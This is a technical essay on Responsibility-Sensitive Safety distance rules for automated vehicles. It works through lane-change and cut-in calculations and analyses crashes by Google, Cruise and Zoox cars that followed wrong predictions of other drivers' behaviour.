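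Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the lengthwise rules in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. A person guides the proof and the program checks it. In their model, two cars may choose any permitted acceleration while the distance is safe and must respond properly when it is not. The key step shows that the rear car, braking at its minimum rate, never stops past the point where the front car would stop if it braked at its maximum rate. The proof uses symbols for the speeds, braking rates and response time, so it holds for all values that meet its conditions.

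Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distances cannot be shortened, because if the cars start even slightly closer together, some permitted behavior ends in a crash. They proved both results for cars traveling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. An engineer who wants a shorter RSS following distance therefore has to change one of the assumptions behind it.

A monitor derived from the proven model checks actual driving software. In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one time step too long, and the monitor raised an alarm while the proper response could still have prevented the crash.

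The machine-checked proof covers following another car but not changing lanes beside one, because the rules for sideways motion are left to future work. A car must stop before it can reverse, but it can switch from drifting left to drifting right without stopping, so the lengthwise proof doesn't extend easily to sideways motion. The model also leaves out tire friction and measurement errors.

Other researchers take the distance rules as given and verify the Simplex architecture built on them. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the planner regains control only once the distance is safe by a clear margin, which keeps the software from switching back and forth when the distance is near the safe limit.

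### Evading a driver who breaks the rules

If a neighbor keeps moving toward the ego vehicle, the basic rules require only that the ego vehicle not move toward the neighbor, so it could continue at full speed into an avoidable crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore add a duty to evade. When the other driver has failed to respond properly, the ego vehicle must brake or steer away if it can do so legally.

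An evasive maneuver must avoid a collision and leave the two cars in a safe situation. To be legal, it must also stay within the usual acceleration limits and respect the ego vehicle's duties to everyone else. For example, the ego vehicle may not escape a car on its right by swerving into one on its left. If no legal maneuver exists, the ego vehicle has no further duty.

RSS includes a motion forecast because checking whether a maneuver will work requires predicting where the other car will go. The paper calls this forecast a naive prediction. It assumes that each road user keeps its current acceleration, except that one that is slowing down does so only until it stops, and then stays stopped. Lengthwise and sideways motion are forecast separately.

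The naive prediction describes lane changes poorly. A driver cutting in usually straightens out in the middle of the lane, but a car moving sideways at a steady 1 meter per second is predicted to continue across the ego vehicle's lane and out the other side. The software could then accept a maneuver that works only if the other car leaves the lane within a few seconds. Repeating the calculation many times a second corrects much of the error, but possibly too late for gentle braking.

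Still, this prediction cannot weaken the basic guarantee, because it can only add to the duties to brake or steer that the distances impose. If it is wrong, the ego vehicle loses some protection against drivers who break the rules but keeps its protection against everyone else. Designers could replace the naive prediction with a learned one under the same restriction. That would be much safer than putting a learned prediction into the distances themselves, as the later proposal LC-RSS does.

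Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object that the rules leave too much room for bad conduct. They translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations and derived that a car can obey the rules and still facilitate an accident. The result depends on which rules they included and how they translated them, but RSS does aim mainly at avoiding blame, which is a different goal from preventing harm.

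### Friction, slopes and unknown brakes

The formulas need braking rates that nobody on the road knows exactly, for many reasons listed by Koopman and colleagues. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. In a bend, the tires use some of their grip for turning, leaving less for braking. Brakes can be worn, wet or overheated. The vehicle ahead may have better tires, or may brake on a cleared strip of road while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

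They calculated the required gap at 25 meters per second for different ranges of braking ability, using the worst values in each range. The table gives some of their results in meters, with braking in units of g (9.8 meters per second squared).

| Front car's braking | Ego vehicle 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | Ego vehicle 0.3–0.4 g | Ego vehicle 0.6–1.0 g | Ego vehicle above 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
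| 0.6–0.7 g | 681.7 | 86.4 | 26.9 | 5.3 |
| Above 1 g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

In the bottom row, the front car's braking has no upper limit, so the calculation assumes that the car stops instantly. A car that always prepared for this worst case would keep more than 700 meters from the car in front. A shorter gap that relies on good grip can lead to a severe collision if the road is slippery. In the earlier example at 30 m/s, suppose the ego vehicle keeps the 39-meter gap calculated for braking at 6 m/s², but the road allows only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it at about 18 m/s, or 64 km/h.

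The 2017 paper allows for different parameters on wet, icy and snowy roads. Koopman and colleagues extend this idea to respond to their own objection. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour". Engineers prove the distances for the worst case within each region. The software then chooses the region that fits the current conditions, and the remaining uncertainty is whether it has chosen correctly. Koopman's co-author Jack Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye and supported the research.

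They admit that this may look like just moving the uncertainty somewhere else. It helps because the proofs stay valid and engineers can concentrate on one question, which they can partly answer with weather data, maps and occasional brake tests. But the software now uses an estimate to loosen the safety envelope. If it mistakes ice for dry road, the required gap may drop from hundreds of meters to a few dozen, and the proof for dry road gives no protection on ice.

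Koopman and colleagues would also use expectations about other people to choose the region. If the software assumed that every parked car hid a child about to run out, city traffic would stop. They suggest assuming that the risk of a child running out is low at night and high after a ball has rolled into the street. This is sensible driving, but it makes the envelope depend on a forecast of human behavior. That is relaxing use whenever the forecast permits a higher speed.

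### Errors in perception

RSS guarantees nothing about a car that the sensors have missed, and smaller measurement errors change the distances it calculates. In the 79-meter example, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 meter per second makes the calculated minimum gap almost 4 meters too short.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing subsystems should detect every object, so that a dangerous error occurs only if they fail together. They estimate that developers could then validate the sensing with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. Fog that impairs the subsystems at the same time would remove that advantage.

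*PURSS* (perceptual uncertainty aware RSS, 2020), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, builds this uncertainty into the rules. The perception software outputs a set of situations that are credible at a given confidence level, and the ego vehicle may do only what RSS permits in all of them. If the sensors place the car ahead between 75 and 85 meters away with 95 percent confidence, and the required gap is 79 meters, the ego vehicle must act as if the distance were 75 meters. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the probability that the permitted actions are safe is then at least as high as the perception confidence.

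In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) instead start from an acceptable level of risk and enlarge the RSS envelope until the probability that the true envelope is larger falls below that level.

Both methods replace a guarantee that assumed perfect sensors with a probability, which is more realistic. But the probability is only as reliable as the confidence figures used to calculate it. A perception network, like a lane-change predictor, can be badly overconfident in situations unlike its training data, and the software would then calculate an envelope that is too small without any sign of a problem. Koopman and colleagues avoid feeding probabilities through the RSS equations because they think it could cancel much of the benefit of having a proof.

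### Too much caution

A common rule of thumb is to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 60 meters at 30 meters per second. At that speed, the 79-meter gap is 2.6 seconds and the 39-meter gap is 1.3 seconds. If every car is 5 meters long, a lane carries about 1,300 cars per hour with 79-meter gaps and about 2,450 with 39-meter gaps. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a large gap, after which the ego vehicle has to drop back again.

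The usual reply is that the parameters are adjustable. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes them as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", which can differ from place to place. The motion planner paper *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites several attempts to estimate suitable values from recorded traffic, including studies of car following and overtaking on German motorways by Naumann, Stiller and others. It also mentions RSS+, an extension by Oboril.

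Recorded traffic is more useful for finding out which gaps other drivers will tolerate than for deciding which gaps are safe. Most recordings show ordinary driving, in which hardly anyone brakes as hard as they can, so a gap can look harmless in thousands of examples and still be too short for an emergency.

Changing how the car brakes can also reduce the disruption. The original proper response allows the ego vehicle to accelerate until the end of the response time and then requires it to brake firmly, which passengers may find uncomfortable. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to driver assistance with a different braking profile. It argues that most drivers would not mind mild interventions, and that the formal guarantee still applies when everyone complies.

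### Dependence on response time

Every extra tenth of a second of response time adds nearly 5 meters to the 79-meter gap. A car's response time also varies, because its computers take longer in heavy traffic, and longer still if some of the processing happens outside the car.

Dehler and colleagues studied a car that can hand its trajectory planning to a roadside server over a 5G network. In 500 trials, they placed a dummy object in front of a simulated car and measured how long the car took to react. In 99 percent of cases, the response took no more than 0.319 seconds with the car's own planner and 0.450 seconds with the remote one. At 30 meters per second, with the acceleration used earlier and a braking rate of 4 meters per second squared, the required gap is 71 meters with the car's own planner and 77 meters with the remote one.

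Their extension allows remote planning only while the car keeps the longer safe gap. Below that gap, the car starts preparing its own planner but keeps using the remote one, a state they call guarded. It switches to its own planner once the gap is too small for the local response time plus the switching time. The preparation cut the switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds. With the numbers above, the guarded state begins at a gap of 77 meters and ends at 73, which leaves little room if the car ahead is slowing down.

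In eight drives on public roads, the car seven times entered the guarded state and recovered without switching planners. Six times it went from the guarded state to a dangerous one with the fallback prepared, and four times it went directly from safe to dangerous. In simulation, it spent less time in dangerous situations while using the remote planner than two earlier designs did. RSS was also the measure of danger, so a method that switches planners according to RSS was bound to do well.

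The response times are harder to defend because the RSS proof needs an upper limit on them. A value that covers 99 percent of cases is exceeded about once every ten seconds in software that runs ten times a second. Dehler and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later and will probably be on time. That is plausible if slow responses occur at random, but heavy traffic slows the computers, so slow responses are likely to cluster where the gaps are already short.

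## A wrong lane-change forecast beside another car: a calculated example

The RSS formulas make it possible to calculate what happens when a lane-change forecast is wrong. Suppose that cars respond within 0.5 seconds, accelerate sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s², and brake their sideways motion at at least 0.8 m/s², and that the margin μ is 0.1 meters. The last three values come from the *Parameter Discussion* in Intel's documentation for its open-source RSS software.

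Intel set the sideways acceleration limit this low so that cars can pass each other in neighboring lanes. A car 2 meters wide in the middle of a 3-meter lane has half a meter on each side. If it accelerates sideways at 0.2 m/s² for 2 seconds, which is Intel's response time for human drivers, and then slows its sideways motion at 0.8 m/s², it moves exactly half a meter. With a higher limit, RSS would count two cars driving steadily side by side in such lanes as too close.

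The examples also assume a sideways speed of 1 m/s, which is ordinary for a lane change. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports that highway lane changes take 4.3 seconds on average. Moving across a 3.75-meter lane in that time requires an average sideways speed of 0.87 m/s, with a higher peak.

### The gray car stays

The ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane, moving left at 1 m/s toward the gray car, and the gap between their sides is 1.6 meters. The predictor forecasts that the gray car will also move left, but the car stays in its lane. The table shows the required sideways gap in meters, calculated once from the gray car's actual motion and once as if it were already moving away at 1 m/s. Negative numbers represent movement away from the ego vehicle.

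| Contribution to the gap | Gray car's actual motion | Forecast accepted as fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle during the response time | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Ego vehicle while braking sideways | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| Gray car during the response time | 0.025 | −0.475 |
| Gray car while braking sideways | 0.006 | −0.506 |
| Margin μ | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Required gap | 1.41 | 0.40 |

Under checking use, the software ignores the forecast and requires a gap of 1.41 meters between the cars. The ego vehicle reaches that limit after moving 0.19 meters and must then stop its sideways motion. Stopping takes at most another 1.28 meters, which is less than the remaining gap, so the cars do not touch. Because of the wrong forecast, the ego vehicle loses a few seconds and abandons the lane change.

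Under relaxing use, the software accepts the forecast and lets the ego vehicle continue until the gap is 0.40 meters. The ego vehicle may need 1.28 meters to stop moving sideways, so it hits the gray car. The collision happens about 0.4 seconds after the alarm, before the sideways braking begins.

Accounting for the forecast's uncertainty does not necessarily prevent a collision. If the software averages the two gaps, giving the forecast a weight of 90 percent, the result is 0.50 meters, and the cars still collide. With this method, the gap can shrink below the 1.28 meters that the ego vehicle may need if the forecast probability that the gray car will leave exceeds 13 percent. The average is the wrong quantity because the gray car either leaves or stays, and if it stays, the ego vehicle needs the whole distance.

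The software could avoid the crash by dropping the forecast within about 0.3 seconds, while the gap is still at least 1.28 meters. That is difficult if the forecast is for a lane change a second or two away, because the forecast could still be right even though the gray car has not started to change lanes.

The 0.40-meter figure uses the correct sign for a car that is moving away. With the sign error in the 2017 formula, the required gap would be 1.41 meters even if the software accepted the forecast, so for these values the error cancels the forecast's effect. Correcting the sign, though otherwise an improvement, would also remove this accidental protection.

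Under RSS, the ego vehicle is responsible for this crash. Both drivers must brake their sideways motion, but the gray car has none, so only the ego vehicle has to act. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies the rules to common crash types listed by the American road safety regulator, assigns responsibility the same way when a car drifts out of its lane.

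Even under checking use, the ego vehicle relies on the gray car not to swerve toward it. The 1.41 meters allow for a sideways acceleration of only 0.2 m/s², and some drivers exceed that. *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) reports sideways accelerations of up to 1.18 m/s² and sideways speeds of up to 0.31 m/s among vehicles passing each other in opposite directions, based on drone recordings from a German university campus.

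If the gray car accelerated at 1.18 m/s² for the whole response time, the required gap would be 1.75 meters. Only 1.6 meters are available, so the ego vehicle could not start the maneuver. But the gray car would then reach 0.59 m/s, almost twice the highest speed in the recordings, so the observed peak acceleration was probably brief. With its speed capped at 0.31 m/s, the required gap is 1.56 meters, which just fits. Campus traffic is a poor guide to motorways, but the comparison suggests that Intel's limit describes steady driving better than sudden movements.

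### An unforeseen cut-in

Suppose the ego vehicle is now in the middle lane at 30 m/s. A car traveling at 25 m/s in the right-hand lane pulls out 20 meters ahead, although the predictor expected it to keep its lane. The ego vehicle holds its speed for 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s².

If the other car holds its speed, the ego vehicle comes only 4.6 meters closer before it has slowed to the same speed, which leaves more than 15 meters. If the other driver immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of 51 meters to avoid a collision. With only 20 meters, it hits the other car after about 2 seconds, at a relative speed of 12 m/s (44 km/h). Even if the ego vehicle also braked at 8 m/s², it would need 32 meters. Without this harder braking, the 20-meter gap is enough only if the other driver brakes no harder than about 4.4 m/s².

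The full RSS formula, which also allows for the ego vehicle accelerating at 2 m/s² during the response time, requires a gap of 56 meters. The cars are therefore too close lengthwise before the cut-in begins. Under the principle Hasuo gives for reckless cut-ins, the ego vehicle would not be responsible for a collision.

The basic rules do not require the ego vehicle to brake. Because the sideways distance was violated last, they restrict only sideways motion until the situation is safe again, even after the other car has settled into the lane. Any obligation to brake comes from the separate duty to evade a driver who breaks the rules. Mobileye describes this duty as a "minimal evasive effort" with moderate braking. According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, the company's RSS library does not yet implement evasive maneuvers, so a developer who uses it as a safety check has to add them.

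The envelope detects the cut-in without a forecast. Two cars 2 meters wide, centered in adjacent 3.75-meter lanes, are 1.75 meters apart sideways. If one moves toward the other at 1 m/s, the gap becomes unsafe once that car has moved 0.34 meters, well before it reaches the lane line. Its driver then has half a second to respond. If the driver does nothing, the duty to evade begins about when the car reaches the line.

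A correct forecast would have helped much more. With two seconds' warning, the ego vehicle could have slowed to 25 m/s by braking gently at 2.5 m/s². The other car would then have entered 25 meters ahead at the same speed. If the ego vehicle does not accelerate during the response time, it needs a gap of 25.5 meters to stay safe when the other driver brakes at 8 m/s², so the gap would have been only 0.5 meters too short.

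Early warning also helped in simulations of other cut-ins. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) tested 50 settings of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. With a sensing delay of 0.3 seconds, the average collision probability was 0.1. Anticipating the cut-in by 0.6 seconds reduced it to 0.01.

Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang (2022), in *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions*, simulated 400 cut-ins 15 meters ahead of a car, with neither driver changing speed. The cars collided in 85 of them. A risk measure based on a learned lane-change forecast warned of the crash an average of 3.4 seconds ahead, compared with 2.5 seconds for a similar measure without the forecast. Wang and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the same simulations, which probably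 favors both measures. In one of the crashes, the forecasts were 88 percent accurate, compared with 95 percent on recorded traffic. Such a predictor helps a planner a lot, but the planner still needs a response for the cases the predictor misses.

An automated vehicle can also be the car changing lanes. United Nations Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, sets a minimum distance to the car behind when a system starts a lane change. According to *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025), the distance must be long enough for the driver behind to react in 1.4 seconds, brake at 3 m/s² and still have a one-second gap. At the speeds in this example, the minimum is 36 meters. This is shorter than the RSS distance because the formula does not account for the front car braking, but it would still rule out a cut-in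 at 20 meters.

Mattas and colleagues tested assisted lane changes on a highway near Nashville, where the UN regulation does not apply. They had enough data to examine the gaps for three of the cars, and none of the three systems followed the UN requirement. All three made lane changes that forced the driver behind to slow down, and one of these lane changes was hard for that driver to handle.

### Braking for a cut-in that never comes

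A false alarm can also be dangerous. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s, wrongly predicts that a car will cut in, and brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. Another car is following 30 meters behind at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard.

The two cars have the same braking distance, so the follower needs a gap of 45 meters, the distance it travels before it starts braking. With a gap of only 30 meters, the follower hits the ego vehicle after about 4 seconds at a relative speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h).

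Such followers are common. UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), a study by the German insurers' accident research group, measured gaps between vehicles from drone videos. On three-lane stretches in fairly light traffic, about 10 percent of cars that followed another car were less than one second behind it, or 30 meters at this speed. About 30 percent were less than two seconds behind. In the left-hand lane of two-lane stretches, 28 percent of all gaps were shorter than one second.

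Under RSS, the follower is responsible, because it was too close before the ego vehicle braked and should already have been dropping back. The ego vehicle may brake at 6 m/s² for no reason, because that is within the front car's limit of 8 m/s². Using the safety envelope to check plans therefore does not quite limit the effects of a wrong forecast to discomfort and lost time. The envelope catches plans that bring the ego vehicle too close to others, but it does not prevent needless braking within the limit.

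The planner can reduce this risk by limiting how much speed the ego vehicle loses in response to a forecast. The follower copies the ego vehicle's braking 1.5 seconds later, so the gap shrinks by 1.5 meters for every meter per second the ego vehicle loses. Each second of braking at 6 m/s² shortens the gap by 9 meters. Braking for one second on a false alarm leaves a gap of 21 meters, and braking for more than 3.3 seconds causes a collision.

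If the planner instead brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds, the follower loses only 6 meters of gap. It makes sense to brake gently on a forecast alone and brake hard only once the other car starts to move over. This delays hard braking when the forecast is right, but as the previous example showed, even gentle braking improves safety a lot if it starts two seconds early.

### Two cars enter the same lane

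Now suppose the ego vehicle moves into an empty middle lane from the right while another car, level with it, moves in from the left. The other car had been predicted to keep its lane. Each car is moving sideways at 1 m/s and may need 1.28 meters to stop that sideways motion. Adding the margin to both distances gives a required gap of 2.66 meters, almost twice the gap needed beside a car that stays in its lane.

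If both cars started in the middle of 3.75-meter lanes, they were 5.5 meters apart. The gap shrinks to the 2.66-meter limit after 1.4 seconds, when each car is about half a meter over the line. Both must then brake their sideways motion, and if both do, they stay at least 0.1 meters apart. Neither has priority, so if neither responds, both are responsible under RSS.

The ego vehicle cannot prevent this collision by its proper response alone. If the other driver has not noticed the ego vehicle and continues sideways at 1 m/s, the cars touch about 1.5 seconds after the alarm, while the ego vehicle is still slowing its own sideways motion. Under RSS, the other driver would be at fault. If the ego vehicle also braked at 6 m/s² after the response time, it would fall back only about 3 meters relative to the other car before contact, which is less than a car's length.

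Steering away harder would help, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit legal evasive maneuvers to the normal sideways acceleration, here 0.2 m/s², while the proper response requires sideways braking of at least 0.8 m/s². With Intel's values, no maneuver can satisfy both conditions while the ego vehicle is moving sideways, so it has no duty to evade during that time. To resolve this conflict, a developer would have to allow more sideways acceleration in emergencies than in normal driving.

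Using the forecast to relax the required gap would again make things worse. Suppose the software accepts the forecast that the other car will keep its lane and sets that car's sideways speed to zero. The required gap then falls from 2.66 to 1.41 meters. Even if the other driver responds as RSS requires when the gap reaches 2.66 meters, by the time it has shrunk to 1.41 meters that car still needs 0.64 meters to stop moving sideways. The ego vehicle needs at least another 1.13 meters, for a total of at least 1.77, so the cars collide because the ego vehicle responded too late.

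### Different response times and sideways speeds

The sideways results depend on the assumed response time and speed, some more than others. In the table, distances are in meters, and the accepted forecast always has the gray car moving away at 1 m/s. In the last column, each car moves toward the other at the speed shown.

| Response time | Sideways speed | Ego vehicle needs to stop | Gap if gray car stays | Gap if forecast is accepted | Gap if both cars move in |
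|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 m/s | 1.28 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 2.66 |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s | 2.38 | 2.51 | 1.49 | 4.85 |
| 1.0 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.10 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 m/s | 2.00 | 2.23 | 0.80 | 4.10 |
| 1.0 s | 1.5 m/s | 3.41 | 3.63 | 2.21 | 6.91 |

The collision under relaxing use is the most robust of these results. In every row, the gap based on the forecast is smaller than the distance the ego vehicle may need to stop its sideways motion. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, this is true at any sideways speed above 0.1 m/s. A faster computer or a gentler lane change would not solve the problem, because the software relies on about a meter of space that the gray car never vacates.

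Small changes in response time or sideways speed have a much larger effect on whether checking use lets the ego vehicle start the maneuver. With 1.6 meters between the cars, the ego vehicle has no room to move if the response time is 0.62 seconds instead of 0.5, or if the sideways speed is 1.1 m/s instead of 1. At 0.5 m/s, it may come within 0.63 meters of the other car. A planner that moves the vehicle over slowly can therefore use more of the available space under the same safety rules.

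The ego vehicle's response time makes little difference to the outcome of the unforeseen cut-in. If the other car holds its speed, a 2-second response time uses up 12 of the 20 meters, and the cars still don't crash. If the other car brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle would need 36 meters, more than the 20 available, even if it responded instantly. The other car's sideways speed affects how early the envelope triggers an alarm. At 0.5 m/s, the alarm comes when the car is already about 0.25 meters over the line, while at 1 m/s it comes half a meter before the line.

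Whether a false alarm leads to a rear-end crash depends heavily on how quickly the following driver reacts. A driver who reacts in 1 second needs exactly the 30 meters available. One who takes 2 seconds needs 60 meters and hits the ego vehicle at a relative speed of 12 m/s. The ego vehicle's software can measure the gap behind it but not how attentive that driver is.

When two cars enter the same lane, the other driver's response time matters as much as the ego vehicle's. Intel suggests 1 second for the ego vehicle and 2 seconds for everyone else. With those values, two cars each moving sideways at 1 m/s need a gap of 5.7 meters, but cars in the middle of the two outer lanes are only 5.5 meters apart. The software would therefore have to stop the lane change as soon as both cars reached that speed. With 0.5 seconds for both, it would let the lane change continue until the cars were 2.66 meters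 apart, which is safe only if the other driver reacts about as fast as a computer.

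## Three crashes that followed a wrong prediction: Google, Cruise and Zoox

Automated cars have crashed on public roads because they wrongly predicted what another driver would do. The records of three such crashes are detailed enough for a rough comparison with the RSS distances. In 2016, a Google car predicted that a bus would let it in. In 2022, a car run by the robotaxi company Cruise predicted that an oncoming car would turn right. In 2025, a robotaxi built by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox predicted that a car would pull out in front of it. The companies wrote most of these records, and none includes a description of how the predictions, the planner and any separate safety check were connected.

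### Google: a bus that did not yield

On February 14, 2016, a Lexus SUV running Google's driving software was heading east on El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, preparing to turn right. *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the accident report Google filed with the state. The right-hand lane was wide enough for turning cars to pass those going straight, so the Lexus moved to the right side of the lane to pass cars waiting at the light. Sandbags around a storm drain then blocked its way, and it stopped. When the light turned green, a few cars passed on its left, and the Lexus began to move back toward the middle of the lane as a public bus approached from behind.

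The test driver saw the bus in the mirror and believed it would slow down or stop. About three seconds later, the Lexus hit the side of the bus. The Lexus was moving at less than 2 mph (0.9 m/s) and the bus at about 15 mph (6.7 m/s).

The software had made the same prediction as the test driver. Valvur (2016), in *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*, reports that Chris Urmson, who ran the project, said the car had detected and tracked the bus and predicted that it would slow down. The sensors had therefore worked, and the failure was in the prediction, an error of a kind that a three-maneuver predictor cannot detect.

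Nobody was hurt. Pritchard (2016), in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus*, reports that the impact crumpled the left front of the Lexus, flattened a tire and tore off a radar unit, which lodged in the bus's doors. The damage to the bus came to between $2,000 and $3,000. Video from the bus showed little more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle ahead, so the Lexus could fit in comfortably only if the bus dropped back.

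At a steady 15 mph, the bus covered 20 meters in the three seconds before the crash. RSS treats the bus as the rear vehicle and the Lexus as the front one. If the bus can brake at 4 m/s² and the Lexus at 8 m/s², the required gap depends mainly on how fast the bus driver responds and whether the bus speeds up in the meantime.

| Bus driver's response time | Bus first accelerates at 2 m/s² | Bus first holds its speed |
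|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 11 | 9 |
| 1 s | 17 | 12 |
| 2 s | 32 | 19 |

With a 1-second response and the acceleration that RSS normally assumes, the required gap is 17 meters. The bus covered 20 meters, but RSS measures the gap from the front of the bus to the rear of the Lexus, which is nearly 5 meters long, so at most about 15 meters were available. That is 2 meters too short, although it would be enough if the bus held its speed instead of accelerating. With Intel's 2-second response time for human drivers, the gap was too short whether or not the bus accelerated.

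Three seconds before contact is also an early moment to measure the gap. RSS uses the gap behind the Lexus when the sideways distance became unsafe. Google did not publish the sideways speed, but if it was 0.5 m/s and both drivers respond within 1 second, the values from the motorway example give a required sideways distance of 1.13 meters. The Lexus crossed that limit about 2.3 seconds before contact. By then, the bus was at most 10 meters behind the Lexus's rear bumper, which is too close in both columns of the table. RSS would therefore have required the Lexus to stop moving over, and would hold it responsible for failing to do so. With the other assumptions unchanged, the case would be borderline again only if the Lexus had moved sideways much more slowly.

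The Lexus could have stopped easily, since a car moving at 0.9 m/s that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about 55 centimeters. A safety envelope that did not depend on the forecast would have kept the Lexus beside the sandbags until the bus had passed, a delay of a few seconds. Google's documents do not describe such a check or give the probability the software assigned to the bus yielding.

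The car had a second safety layer because California required a person in the driver's seat who could take over. That person gave little protection here because they wrongly expected the bus to yield, as the software had predicted, and did not intervene.

Google accepted "some responsibility", and the transit agency concluded that its driver had none. Pritchard reports that Google adjusted its software's forecasts to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield than other traffic. That should make the same mistake rarer, but a car whose safety depends on the forecast can still crash when a small car fails to yield.

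### Cruise: a safety feature that acted on a forecast

Cruise had a layer that braked whenever a collision looked likely, and it contributed to a crash on June 3, 2022. A designer might add such a layer based on the Google crash alone.

A driverless Cruise car heading east on Geary Boulevard in San Francisco began an unprotected left turn, crossing oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A Toyota Prius was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right-turning cars. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right into the side street the Cruise car was entering, and a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a severe frontal collision. The Prius instead left the turning lane, went straight through the intersection and hit the right rear of the Cruise car, which had stopped partway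 through its turn.

The collision damaged the car's right rear door, panel and wheel, according to Cruise's report to the California authorities, which the AI Incident Database reprints as *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022). Paramedics took one of the car's three back-seat passengers to the hospital. Medical staff treated the driver of the Prius and a passenger at the scene. Creative Collaboration's *Cruise passenger was taken to hospital following self-driving crash* (2022) adds that the Prius driver was working for Uber and that the police issued no citations.

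The police report named the Prius as the "party at most fault" because of its speed and its use of the turning lane. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) focused more on the software and suggested that Cruise file a recall, which Cruise did for the 80 cars running that version. NHTSA's summary, quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalls, revises self-driving software after crash*, said the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle’s path" or react too little to a sudden change of path. The two judgments are compatible because the other driver can be mostly at fault for a crash that better software would have avoided.

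Cruise emphasized that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. One event in that many turns is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 26,000. The count also includes all turns made before the July update, and the recalled version had been in use for only three weeks when the crash happened. Most of those turns presumably didn't involve a speeding car in the wrong lane, so the figure is weak evidence of how the software handled such a car.

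The forecast relied on the Prius's lane. Cruise told NHTSA that the car "reasonably indicated" a right turn by being in the right-turn lane, but its speed was evidence against a turn. A car whose tires can provide 7 m/s² of sideways acceleration can take a corner with a 10-meter radius at no more than about 8 m/s, or 19 mph. Slowing from 40 mph to that speed takes about 16 meters at 8 m/s², and far more under normal braking. A Prius still going 40 mph within 16 meters of such a corner could not have made the turn.

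So an envelope that used physical limits could have ruled out the predicted turn at close range. This could have helped only if the Prius was already that close when the Cruise car braked, since from farther back it could still have turned or gone straight. The filing does not give the distance.

An envelope that did not rely on the forecast would have had to keep the Cruise car clear of both paths the Prius might take. This is hard in mid-turn, because stopping blocked the path straight ahead and continuing risked a collision if the Prius turned. Cruise describes this as a choice between two risks. Given where the Prius hit, another 2 or 3 meters of travel would probably have taken the Cruise car out of its way, but the software could not have determined that continuing was the better choice without knowing what the Prius would do.

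The software could have made a safer decision before the car entered the oncoming lanes. If crossing those lanes takes 4 seconds, an oncoming car travels 45 meters in that time at 25 mph and 72 meters at 40 mph. Software that used the Prius's measured speed, and required enough time to cross whether or not the Prius turned, would have waited unless the Prius was more than 72 meters away. The filing doesn't specify how far away the Prius was when the turn began, or whether the sensors had measured its speed by then.

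The crash also shows that adding braking is not always safe. RSS allows a naive forecast to trigger evasive maneuvers, on the reasoning that these only add to the car's other requirements. That works well when a car is following another, because braking harder increases the distance to the car ahead. But in an intersection, a car that brakes may stop in another road user's path.

At first, Cruise stopped all unprotected left turns and shrank its service area. It gradually brought the turns back after a July 6 update improved the software's predictions. Cruise says the updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. KVIA reported that a Cruise spokeswoman declined to say what the car could have done differently or to release the video, so outsiders cannot check this claim. Cruise does not say in the filing whether the reflexive planner still uses the same forecasts.

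### Zoox: steering around a car that had stopped

In the Zoox crash, the robotaxi treated another road user as if it had already moved. On April 8, 2025, the empty robotaxi was driving in Las Vegas when a car approached its lane from the side. According to the company's account, printed in Autonomous Vehicle International, the robotaxi expected the car to continue forward, so it slowed down and steered right, presumably to pass behind it. But the car stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard and hit it, causing minor damage to both vehicles and no injuries.

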